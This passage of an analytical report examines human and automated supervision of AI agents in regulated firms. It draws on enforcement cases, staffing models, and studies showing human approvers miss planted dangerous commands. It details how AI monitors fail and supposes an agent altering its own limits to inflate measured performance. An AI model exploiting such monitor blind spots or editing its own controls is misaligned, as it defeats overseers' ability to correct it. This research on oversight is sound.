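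A monitoring system can also stop working without anyone noticing. In the same set of cases, FINRA found that a technical fault at Cantor Fitzgerald had left a report on possible pricing problems empty for 75 trading days. At Raymond James, a filter had kept more than a million mutual fund purchases out of the automated surveillance system. An empty report looks the same whether nothing is wrong or the monitor is broken. If the imaginary broker-dealer uses AI agents to monitor its other agents, somebody should read the conversations the monitor flags and also check that it received all 20,000 of the day's conversations.

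People at BBVA Securities checked the order information entered into the system, but the firm's software added further details before reporting the trades, and nobody checked the finished reports for accuracy. FINRA fined the firm $175,000. A supervisor who approves an AI agent's instructions but never reads its messages to customers would leave a similar gap.

### Software that approved customers

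Inexperienced investors can lose a lot of money trading options, so FINRA's rules require a qualified person at the firm to approve each customer who wants to trade them. Robinhood, an online broker, gave most of this work to what it called "option account approval bots". FINRA found that the firm's principals exercised only limited oversight of the bots, which often approved people based on inconsistent or illogical information. Robinhood approved thousands of customers who did not meet its own criteria or whose accounts contained red flags.

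In 2021 Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution, which FINRA (2021) called its largest financial penalty ever. The total also covers misleading information that Robinhood gave to millions of customers and the failure of its systems in March 2020, so it doesn't measure the penalty for unsupervised bots alone. Robinhood had handed a principal's decision to software. Under FINRA's approach, the firm could automate the preparation of each decision, but its principals still had to supervise the results.

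Brex Treasury offered cash management accounts to businesses and used software to verify who was behind them. The software could approve an application, reject it, ask for more information or escalate it to a person. According to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $900k fine on Brex Treasury*, a machine-learning model began scoring applicants in early 2021, and a low enough risk score let an application skip human review of some fraud checks.

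Brex had developed the model mainly from data on its existing customers, which were mid-sized or venture-backed companies. It then used the model on small businesses, a riskier group, without reasonable procedures for testing whether it worked on them. In 2020 and 2021, Brex approved hundreds of potentially fraudulent accounts, whose holders attempted more than $15 million in transactions using deposits that failed to settle. Brex paid $900,000 for breaking FINRA's rule on money-laundering controls.

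An outside supplier sent Brex fraud scores with codes explaining them, including one for identities reported stolen, but Brex's software did not evaluate this information reasonably. A person might have done better, but the model helped decide which applications people saw. Andon Market had the same weakness when its founders waited for Luna to report problems. FX News Group reports that FINRA also found Brex's manual screening inadequate, so sending more applications to the reviewers would not have been enough.

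FINRA has fined other firms for automated checks that were too easy to pass. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SoFi Securities Hit With $1.1M FINRA Fine Over Theft in Cash Accounts* (2024), SoFi's "largely automated" process for approving accounts was vulnerable to people using fictitious or stolen identities, and thieves stole $2.5 million.

Another online broker, Stash Capital, paid a $450,000 fine. According to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Customer Identification*, when the firm's software rejected an application or could not reach a result, the firm ran further automated reviews that did not address the reason for the original result. A second AI agent adds little supervision if it does not examine the reason for the first one's result. The fine was also small for a firm of this size, at about five cents per account. Stash had more than 9 million accounts by the end of 2023,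 according to Nicholson's *FINRA Fines Stash Capital $450K for AML, Identity Theft Program Failures*.

### Relying on a supplier's promise

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca over TSB Bank's move to a new computer system. He is the only person in these cases who paid personally for poor supervision. The work was outsourced rather than automated, but a firm that runs on rented AI agents depends on suppliers in much the same way.

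TSB had hired SABIS, an IT business owned by its Spanish parent company, to build and run the new system. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts. When the bank moved its customers' data in April 2018, its online, telephone and branch services suffered failures. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it.

As chief information officer, Abarca was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), he relied on a letter SABIS sent him about two weeks before the move, which said it was confident the system would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the assurances from SABIS's most important suppliers were partly predictions. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before the board made its decision. He told the board in one paragraph that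 SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's main briefing document was 972 pages long, but the board papers did not include SABIS's letter.

Abarca also had warning signs from the few services TSB had already moved, including its mobile app and cash machines. The bank had problems with each group it moved, but he did not make sure that it formally reassessed SABIS in light of those problems. The regulator concluded that he had broken the rule requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation.

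The Prudential Regulation Authority set Abarca's fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. TSB had separately paid the same regulator £18.9 million. The regulator did not find that Abarca had acted dishonestly or recklessly, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing an earlier date for the move. His case shows that a UK manager who makes some sensible decisions can still be personally liable for accepting a supplier's assurance on a critical point without testing it.

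A vendor of AI agents may likewise depend on a model developer and a cloud provider that the agent-run firm has never dealt with. Before relying on the vendor's assurances about a new model, the firm's manager would need to ask which tests the vendor had finished, who ran them and what had gone wrong in earlier releases. If the answers were several weeks old, the manager would need to ask again.

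### Leaving a known weakness open

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, uses computer models to decide which securities to buy and sell. In January 2025 its two advisory companies settled SEC charges over weaknesses in some of the models. Employees had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019, but the companies did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts affected and paid $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of the SEC's whistleblower rule.

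The SEC later charged a former model developer, Jian Wu, with fraud, alleging that he manipulated models to obtain millions of dollars in pay (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025).

The SEC charged Two Sigma with, among other things, failing reasonably to supervise an employee. Like section 15(b), the law on investment advisers covers only the supervision of "another person", so this charge would have been hard to bring if an AI agent had changed the models to improve its own measured performance. The SEC could still have charged Two Sigma, as it did, with breaching its duty to clients and having inadequate written policies. An agent-run firm that knows its AI agents can alter their own limits or instructions, and leaves that access open, could face both of those charges even if no human acted dishonestly.

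### A drug maker that relied on AI agents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs. After inspecting its factory, the FDA sent its owner and president a warning letter dated 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The firm had told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product.

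The FDA told Purolea that a firm using AI to help create documents must review them for accuracy and compliance with the rules, according to AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again*. The agency did not object to the use of AI agents as such. Purolea had apparently used the documents without further review, and it has since stopped making drugs, as *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports. AI was only part of the problem, because the inspectors also found that the firm had not tested ingredients for identity and purity.

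Inspectors also asked why Purolea had not carried out process validation, which means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process consistently produces the intended drug. According to Hubmayr's *What You’re Not Told by AI*, the firm answered, "The AI never told us it was required." An omission like this is harder to catch than a false statement, because a reviewer may find every procedure an AI agent wrote correct and still not notice that one is missing. To find the gap, the reviewer has to know the regulations already or compare the documents with a list that did not come from the agent.

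US drug regulations require a quality unit to approve or reject the firm's procedures and specifications. They also require one person to prepare and sign each master production record and a second person to check it independently and sign it. An AI agent can draft the record, but under the rule's wording it cannot serve as either person, so a drug maker needs at least two people for this task.

NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts Purolea's letter as the fourth from the FDA to mention AI. The earlier letters concerned whether an AI system was a medical device that the FDA should regulate, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). Purolea's letter instead concerned the firm's reliance on AI in its own regulated work, which is much closer to the position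 of an agent-run firm. A warning letter is a mild sanction because it imposes no fine, though the FDA can go to court to seize products or stop production if the firm does not correct the violations.

The FTC has used consumer law against companies that supervised AI poorly. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after alleging that the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy or tracked its false alerts. In 2025 DoNotPay, a start-up that advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 in another FTC case. It had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had retained no lawyers. However, the FTC charged it with deceptive advertising, and a firm that made no such claim about an equally untested chatbot would not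 have faced that charge.

### The main cases compared

| Case | Work | Who had to supervise it | Missed warning | Main rule | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2013 | Sending orders to exchanges | The firm, whose chief executive certified its controls | 97 emails before the market opened | SEC market access rule | Firm paid $12 million |
| Robinhood, 2021 | Approving customers for options trading | The firm's principals | Illogical answers and other red flags in customers' accounts | FINRA rules on options accounts and supervision | Firm paid a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution, partly for other failings |
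| Carlos Abarca of TSB, 2023 | Computer services outsourced to SABIS | Abarca, as chief information officer | Problems with services already moved, and unfinished tests | Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 | Abarca paid £81,620 |
| Brex Treasury, 2024 | Verifying customers' identities | The firm | Mismatched details and fraud codes | FINRA Rule 3310(b) on money-laundering controls | Firm paid $900,000 |
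| Two Sigma, 2025 | Choosing investments | The two advisory companies | Weaknesses that employees had recognised by 2019 | Investment Advisers Act | Companies paid $90 million and repaid $165 million |
| Purolea, 2026 | Writing drug specifications and production records | The firm's quality unit | None reported | FDA rules on drug manufacturing | Warning letter, no fine |

In the five financial cases, the firm or manager already had information that should have prompted action. At Knight and Brex, that information did not reach anyone with a clear duty to act on it. At Two Sigma and TSB, people knew about the weakness and did too little. More monitoring software would have helped little in any of these cases unless the firm had also decided who must respond, how quickly, and what that person could switch off.

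The regulators objected to missing tests, limits and reviews, not to automation itself or to low staff numbers. An agent-run firm therefore has some room to argue that three people are enough, provided it can show that its controls work. However, these cases offer little guidance on when three people are too few.

### How far the cases apply to agent-run firms

The lessons about limits carry over best to AI agents. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to SMARS, the router would have stopped regardless of what caused the error. A limit on how much an AI agent can spend or trade works the same way, and nobody has to predict what the agent will do wrong. Knight's unread emails are also relevant, because AI agents can produce far more messages than a few people could read.

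The lessons about testing apply less well to AI agents. Knight's router ran fixed code, so anyone who found and removed the old function on the eighth server could have been fairly sure that the problem was gone. An AI agent can respond differently to two customers who ask nearly the same question, so correcting one error gives much less assurance. Brex is a better comparison because its model became unreliable when the firm used it on a new group of customers. But that model produced only a score, which is much easier to validate than an agent that plans its own steps and writes to customers.

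Most of these firms also had far more people than a firm run mostly by AI agents. TSB had a risk department, internal auditors and outside consultants who produced more than 40 reports, and Knight had compliance staff who reviewed its controls. Firms like these can usually find a second person to check something when a regulator says they should have. In a firm of three, that person may already be supervising sales, complaints and the accounts. Regulators might accept less formal procedures from a small firm, but they are unlikely to accept that nobody checked an installation that could lose $460 million.

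The cases also have limited legal weight. Knight and the firms in FINRA's 2024 cases settled without admitting or denying the findings, and Abarca also settled. No court tested the regulators' reading of the rules, and a settlement does not bind a court in a later case against someone else. A firm may settle because fighting would cost more than the fine, so the regulator might not have been able to prove everything it alleged. Supervisors can still expect the same regulators to look for similar failings.

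The lack of a case against an agent-run firm is weak evidence about whether such firms supervise their AI agents well, because regulators usually act years after the event. Abarca's fine came five years after TSB's failure. Stash settled on 20 March 2026 over failings that ended in June 2023 (Orrick, *FINRA fines firm $450K for alleged BSA/AML, customer identification deficiencies*, 2026). Even Knight, whose losses were public within days, took more than 14 months to settle. At that pace, sanctions for what agent-run firms did in 2026 might not appear until 2028 or later.

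## How many AI agents can one person supervise?

The rules on supervision do not cap the number of AI agents one person may oversee. Engineers have studied a similar question about robots and drones since the early 2000s. By their method, the imaginary broker-dealer needs about 20 people on duty to supervise its 400 AI agents, but it has three. Even 20 might not be enough, because experiments show that people who check an AI agent's work often miss its mistakes.

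### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right, including the time spent working out what is wrong. In the form engineers commonly use:

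machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The first term counts the other machines a person can attend to while one runs unattended, and the 1 adds that machine back.

Suppose each of the broker-dealer's AI agents can run for 60 minutes before someone needs to spend 3 minutes reading its recent conversations and correcting its instructions. One person can handle 60/3 + 1 = 21 agents, so 400 agents need 20 people. The firm's three people can handle 63.

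This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the supervisor is busy every minute and notices every problem at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding waiting time to interaction time:

machines per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator thinks and acts, but that delay is already part of interaction time. If each AI agent at the broker-dealer waits 3 minutes on average, one person can handle only 11 agents, and the firm needs 37 people.

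Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction on 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% even when the drones acted on their own unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds. Most of that waiting happened because the operator had not noticed a problem. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough. The paper also cites earlier findings that performance suffers significantly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time.

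A firm can measure some of these quantities. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a system for supervising drone fleets, uses timings from three pilot studies. A drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and replanning its route took a person about 51 seconds. The broker-dealer could take similar timings from its logs.

Neglect time is harder to measure for an AI agent that talks to customers than for a simple robot. The robot stops when it meets an obstacle, but a sales agent that starts calling a risky note safe carries on as smoothly as before. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar problem with robots, which can approach a target quickly while heading into a dead end. The 60-minute figure in the example is therefore justified only if someone has checked what the agents do in the second half-hour.

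The formula also assumes that the machines are alike and independent. AI agents that share a model are alike but not independent, and a supplier's update could make all 400 need attention at the same time. One correction might then repair them all, an advantage drone operators rarely have.

### The escalation load

Supervisors may also have to answer AI agents' requests for help. Suppose the broker-dealer's agents escalate 1% of their 20,000 daily interactions and each case takes a person 6 minutes. That makes 200 cases and 20 hours of work a day. If one of the three people runs the firm and the other two have six usable hours each, those two can cover only 12 of the 20 hours.

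The two supervisors can finish 120 cases a day, which leaves 80 unfinished. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses a model of human review of AI output to show that the backlog grows without limit when the average load exceeds reviewers' capacity. After 20 working days, the firm would have 1,600 cases waiting, and a customer whose case joined the queue then would wait more than 13 working days for an answer.

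If the supervisors rushed and spent only 3 minutes on each of the 200 cases, the work would take 10 hours. But *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that errors missed in review come back as extra work. If more than eight of the cases returned as complaints that took 15 minutes each, the load would again exceed 12 hours.

Cutting the load to exactly 12 hours would not be enough either, because cases arrive unevenly. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, treats human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as a queue. In a standard model of such a queue, with two supervisors who average 6 minutes a case, cases wait about 6 minutes on average if the supervisors are busy 70% of the time. The wait rises to 26 minutes at 90% and nearly an hour at 95%. SARC's design automatically refuses an action if no human can deal with it while it is still reversible. That works well for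 a suspicious payment, but less well for a customer's order to sell in a falling market, where refusing also does harm.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the assumptions. The table uses 400 AI agents, 20,000 interactions a day and six usable hours per supervisor.

| Method | Assumption | Supervisors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | 60 minutes unattended, 3 minutes of attention | 20 |
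| Fan-out | The same, with a 3-minute wait | 37 |
| Fan-out | 8 hours unattended, 3 minutes of attention, no wait | 3 |
| Escalation | 1% of interactions, 6 minutes each | 4 |
| Escalation | 0.5% of interactions, 6 minutes each | 2 |
| Escalation | 3% of interactions, 6 minutes each | 10 |
| Escalation | 1% of interactions, 15 minutes each | 9 |

The escalation method gives 4 people because it counts only the cases that AI agents pass on, while the fan-out method gives 20 because it assumes that a person looks at every agent about once an hour. Much of the difference is the time needed to find problems that the agents do not report, such as the attendance policy that Luna forgot.

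A firm can also lower the escalation rate by instructing its agents to escalate less. That reduces the supervisors' work without making any conversation safer, so a low rate is not evidence of good supervision unless someone has checked the cases the agents did not escalate.

### How well do people catch an AI agent's mistakes?

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, has often asked users to approve its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

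The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was testing an automated replacement for these approvals. But the sample is large and the decline is steep. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests people scrutinise a few large decisions better than many small ones.

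People can also miss mistakes while believing they have checked properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants six programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, even though the researchers had warned them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. In 79% of the failures, participants rated their confidence that the work met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

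The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had fixed its hidden defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. A visible failure also made them briefly more alert. They caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from only six people.

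Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds outside programming, the broker-dealer should choose supervisors who know securities well over those who mainly know AI.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new interface set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

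Expertise does not fully protect against automation bias either. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A supervisor at the broker-dealer who sees one mistake in a thousand conversations has even less reason to stay alert.

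### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

These experiments lasted hours at most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage builds up over time.

They argue that an overseer needs awareness of what the AI agent is doing, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People keep these abilities through practice, and they get less practice when the agent does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. A stream of approval requests makes this worse, because people answer routine questions by habit and do not easily switch to careful analysis mid-task.

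Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could also affect how AI agents are trained. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If a tired supervisor approves a confident summary without checking it, the developer may count the approval as a success, and later versions may produce more summaries that are easy to approve and hard to question.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an AI agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change.

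The evidence for short-term fatigue is strong, and Anthropic's later experiment adds to it. The evidence that people who oversee AI agents permanently lose skill is weaker, because it comes from older forms of automation, users' own reports and early research on people who write essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility.

They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether the overseer is still paying attention. They also recommend keeping oversight separate from anyone who benefits when the AI agent's work is approved. These remedies are hard for a firm of three to adopt. If each of the two supervisors spent an hour a day serving customers without AI, the firm would have 10 hours a day for escalated cases instead of 12. It can't keep oversight separate if the supervisors own the firm and profit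 from its sales. The firm also has no junior brokers learning the work, so it will have to hire its next registered principal from a firm that still trains people.

### What monitors, triage and limits can add

Supporters of automation reply that people should not review every action. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the human testers saw, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught six that the check had let through.

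Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the system. Edits within the user's project and actions that only read files go ahead without a check. An AI model checks all other actions quickly, then more carefully if it finds a concern. If the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system turns to a human, or stops if none is available.

In tests, this version blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the AI agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If a monitor performed equally well on the broker-dealer's conversations, of which 20 a day go wrong, it would flag about 17 of those 20, along with 80 harmless ones. At 6 minutes each, two people could review these 97 conversations in under 10 hours of combined work. They would not have time for the 200 cases that the agents escalate themselves, so the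 monitor would have to sort those too.

Whether this works depends largely on the number of false alarms. The quick first look alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would give the broker-dealer about 1,700 false alarms and 170 hours of work a day. It is also uncertain whether a monitor can judge investment advice as accurately as a command to delete files.

Triage, which reserves people's attention for the most suspicious cases, can also improve detection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports one comparison, at a single setting, in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more covert misbehaviour than blanket oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes from a model of tired reviewers that sending them everything can be less safe than sending them less, but it did not test the model on people.

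Setting limits in advance reduces the work further. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that intervening in each action defeats the purpose of using an autonomous system. They propose that people decide beforehand what an AI agent may do and when it must escalate, then inspect the results and revise the rules. At the broker-dealer, a principal could approve a list of 30 products, write the risk warning for each one, and block any order above $10,000 until a person releases it. The principal does most of this work once per product, so that part does not grow with the number of conversations. But someone must still check whether an agent contradicts the warning later in the conversation.

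### When the monitor shares the fault

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that AI monitors face the same risks as the AI agents they monitor, and that they identify problems without preventing them. The second objection holds for a monitor that reads the logs at night, but a monitor that must clear each message before it goes out can prevent harm.

The first objection is harder to answer. In the earlier version of Anthropic's system, one Claude model checked the actions of another. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. The agent had probably made much the same mistake. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision, but this does not help if both models misread the user's request in the same way.

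A monitor can miss many more errors when it shares a fault with the agent it checks. A monitor that misses 17% of errors would leave about three of the broker-dealer's 20 daily mistakes undetected. But if all 20 came from a product summary that both models interpreted as a promise to return the customer's money, the monitor could miss every one. The supervisors would still receive about 80 false alarms that day, so the monitor would seem to be working.

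The firm can use a different model as the monitor, and it can also give the monitor the note's legal terms instead of the summary. A person also needs to read some conversations that the monitor did not flag, because a fault that both models share will not show up in the flagged ones. Anthropic accepts that its check does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high, but its own experiment suggests that people seldom review carefully for long.

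### What would count as reasonable supervision?

A regulator applying the UK's reasonable-steps test or FINRA's requirement of a reasonably designed system could ask whether the firm had compared its supervisors' workload with their available hours. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, examines failures that include oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene. A firm could guard against this by capping each reviewer's daily workload, and by slowing its AI agents or adding reviewers whenever the work exceeded the cap.

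By its own figures, the broker-dealer would exceed a limit of six hours a day for each reviewer. Its supervisors know, or could easily work out, that 80 cases a day go unanswered. They could reduce the load to 12 hours by limiting the agents to 12,000 interactions a day, but would have to go lower to leave any slack. A firm that kept all its agents running because the business was profitable would find it hard to defend its supervision as reasonable.

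A firm can measure how well supervisors catch errors by planting some in the work they review. This gives better evidence than approval logs, which don't show whether anyone checked the work, or supervisors' confidence, which is a poor guide to how many errors they missed. If a supervisor catches nine out of ten planted errors in the first hour of a shift and four out of ten in the last, the firm has a reason to shorten the shift. Some firms may avoid such tests because the results could be used against them, so regulators would need to treat a lack of testing as a weakness too.

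AI monitors could eventually become part of what reasonable care requires. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radio receivers, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. A court could similarly hold a firm responsible if it relied on tired reviewers when a tested monitor was cheap and available. The monitor would not satisfy a rule that requires a registered principal's own review, so the firm might need both the monitor and the human reviewer.

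A standard for individuals also has to allow for what people can do. In Anthropic's experiment, about 95% of testers who saw the dangerous command after 50 or more requests let it through. A supervisor who made the same mistake would have done no worse than most people, and punishing them would support the complaint about liability sponges. A regulator would have a stronger case against a manager who never tested whether anyone could do the job.

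## How could the law set a minimum of human oversight for each scale of operation?

Several existing rules require more supervisors as an operation grows. They base the number on offices, technicians, reactors or aircraft, not AI agents, but they show how legislators have chosen a unit to count and how a firm can qualify for an exception.

### Supervisors per office, pharmacy, reactor and drone

The closest example to the imaginary broker-dealer concerns firms with several offices. A broker-dealer must register an "office of supervisory jurisdiction" wherever it does certain sensitive work, such as executing orders or giving final approval to new accounts. Supplementary material .03 in FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each of these offices to have an on-site principal who is physically present on a regular and routine basis. FINRA therefore presumes that nobody will be the on-site principal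 for more than one office.

A firm can depart from the presumption without asking FINRA first. It must consider whether the principal is qualified, has the "capacity and time" to supervise each location, also sells to customers, and can travel between the offices regularly. It must also consider what each office does, including its volume of business and the complexity of its products. The firm must record why it considers the arrangement reasonable, and FINRA can challenge those reasons.

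FINRA's limit of one office follows from the need for physical presence, not from a measurement of how much one principal can supervise. When the SEC consulted on the rule in 2013, it received 17 individual letters and 560 copies of a form letter. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc. Notice Posted in Federal Register*, commenters objected to the presumption itself and to the lack of a cost-benefit analysis.

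A firm's office count can also change while its work stays the same. In 2024 FINRA began to treat some supervisors' homes as ordinary non-branch locations, which a firm normally has to inspect every three years instead of every year, according to the notice on govinfo. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-02 Attachment A* (2024) left the presumption unchanged, but a supervisor's home that qualifies no longer counts toward the number of offices.

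The presumption would not apply to the imaginary firm, because all 400 of its AI agents run from one office, and it still would not apply if the firm ran 4,000 from there. The factors would be more useful, because a firm whose supervisors can finish only 120 of the 200 cases they receive each day could hardly state in writing that they have the capacity and time.

Many US states limit how many technicians a pharmacist may supervise. Florida's statute sets the limit at one technician per pharmacist but lets the state's pharmacy board allow more. The board permits up to three in pharmacies that prepare sterile drugs, which is riskier work, and more in those that don't. California long allowed most community pharmacies one technician for the first pharmacist and two for each additional pharmacist, until a 2025 law relaxed the limit. Arizona and Michigan set no ratio. Pharmacies in these states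 do much the same work, so such large differences suggest that the numbers come more from judgement and bargaining than from evidence about errors. The ratios apply only to people, so a pharmacy that replaces its technicians with a dispensing robot does not need another pharmacist to supervise the robot.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets minimum staffing for nuclear plants by the number of reactors and control rooms. The table in section 50.54(m) of its rules requires two senior operators and two operators on each shift for a single running reactor. Two reactors require five people if they share a control room and seven if they have separate ones. The table dates from the years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It is meant to ensure that enough licensed people are on site in an emergency, even though they have little to do on a normal day.

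NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, wanted to build a plant with up to 12 reactors run from one control room, which the table does not cover. It put crews through demanding scenarios in a simulator and measured their workload and performance. The NRC first accepted a minimum of six licensed operators, and in 2021 it accepted three. NuScale's number has the best evidence of any in these rules, because people tried to do the job before the regulator approved it. An agent-run firm could seek an exception in the same way, by testing whether its supervisors catch planted errors during a surge of difficult cases.

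Drone pilots in the United States may fly only one drone at a time unless they show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the flight would be safe and receive a waiver. Companies that stage drone light shows have obtained waivers to let one pilot control hundreds. In August 2025 the FAA proposed different rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which would let a delivery company operate up to 100 active drones under a simple permit. A company operating more than 100 would need a certificate and have heavier duties.

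Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a natural person, the technical supervisor, who can switch a driverless vehicle off and approve manoeuvres, but it does not specify how many vehicles that person may supervise. The law can be flexible because the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop if it loses its connection to the supervisor, so an overloaded supervisor is more likely to cause a traffic jam than a crash. Many AI agents have no equivalent of a safe stop. For example, a trading agent that freezes while holding a falling stock keeps losing the customer's money.

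| Rule | What it counts | Limit or minimum | Basis for the number | How to get an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110.03 | Supervisory offices | One per on-site principal, as a presumption | Physical presence | The firm records its reasons, and FINRA may challenge them |
| Florida pharmacy law | Technicians | One per pharmacist, unless the board allows more | Judgement, stricter for riskier work | The board's rules allow more for certain work |
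| NRC section 50.54(m) | Running reactors and control rooms | Four people for one reactor, five to seven for two | Emergencies | Evidence such as simulator tests |
| FAA drone rule | Drones in the air | One per pilot | Caution about divided attention | A waiver, if the applicant shows the flight is safe |
| German driverless-vehicle law | Nothing | A human supervisor, with no ratio | The vehicle can stop itself | Not needed |

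### Utah reduces human review in stages

Utah has tried a minimum that loosens as an AI system gains a track record. On 5 October 2026 a pilot began there that lets an AI from the start-up Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. Beyond the 500th, the physician checks a weekly sample.

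Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes specified rules for 12 months from the day Nolla's service opens, and only for the activities in the company's proposal. Nolla can't change its safety protocol unless every party signs an amendment. It remains fully responsible for monitoring the system, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes. It also may not imply that the state endorses its product. The agreement provides for state-vetted outside auditors to check the results using data that does not identify patients.

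According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant such relief. Applicants submit a detailed deployment and safety plan, and the office consults practising specialists on health-care proposals.

Utah had already tried this with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible, because an AI that handles blood-pressure tablets well may still make mistakes with antidepressants. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state told its medical licensing board that Doctronic also had to demonstrate consistent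 safety in each phase before starting the next.

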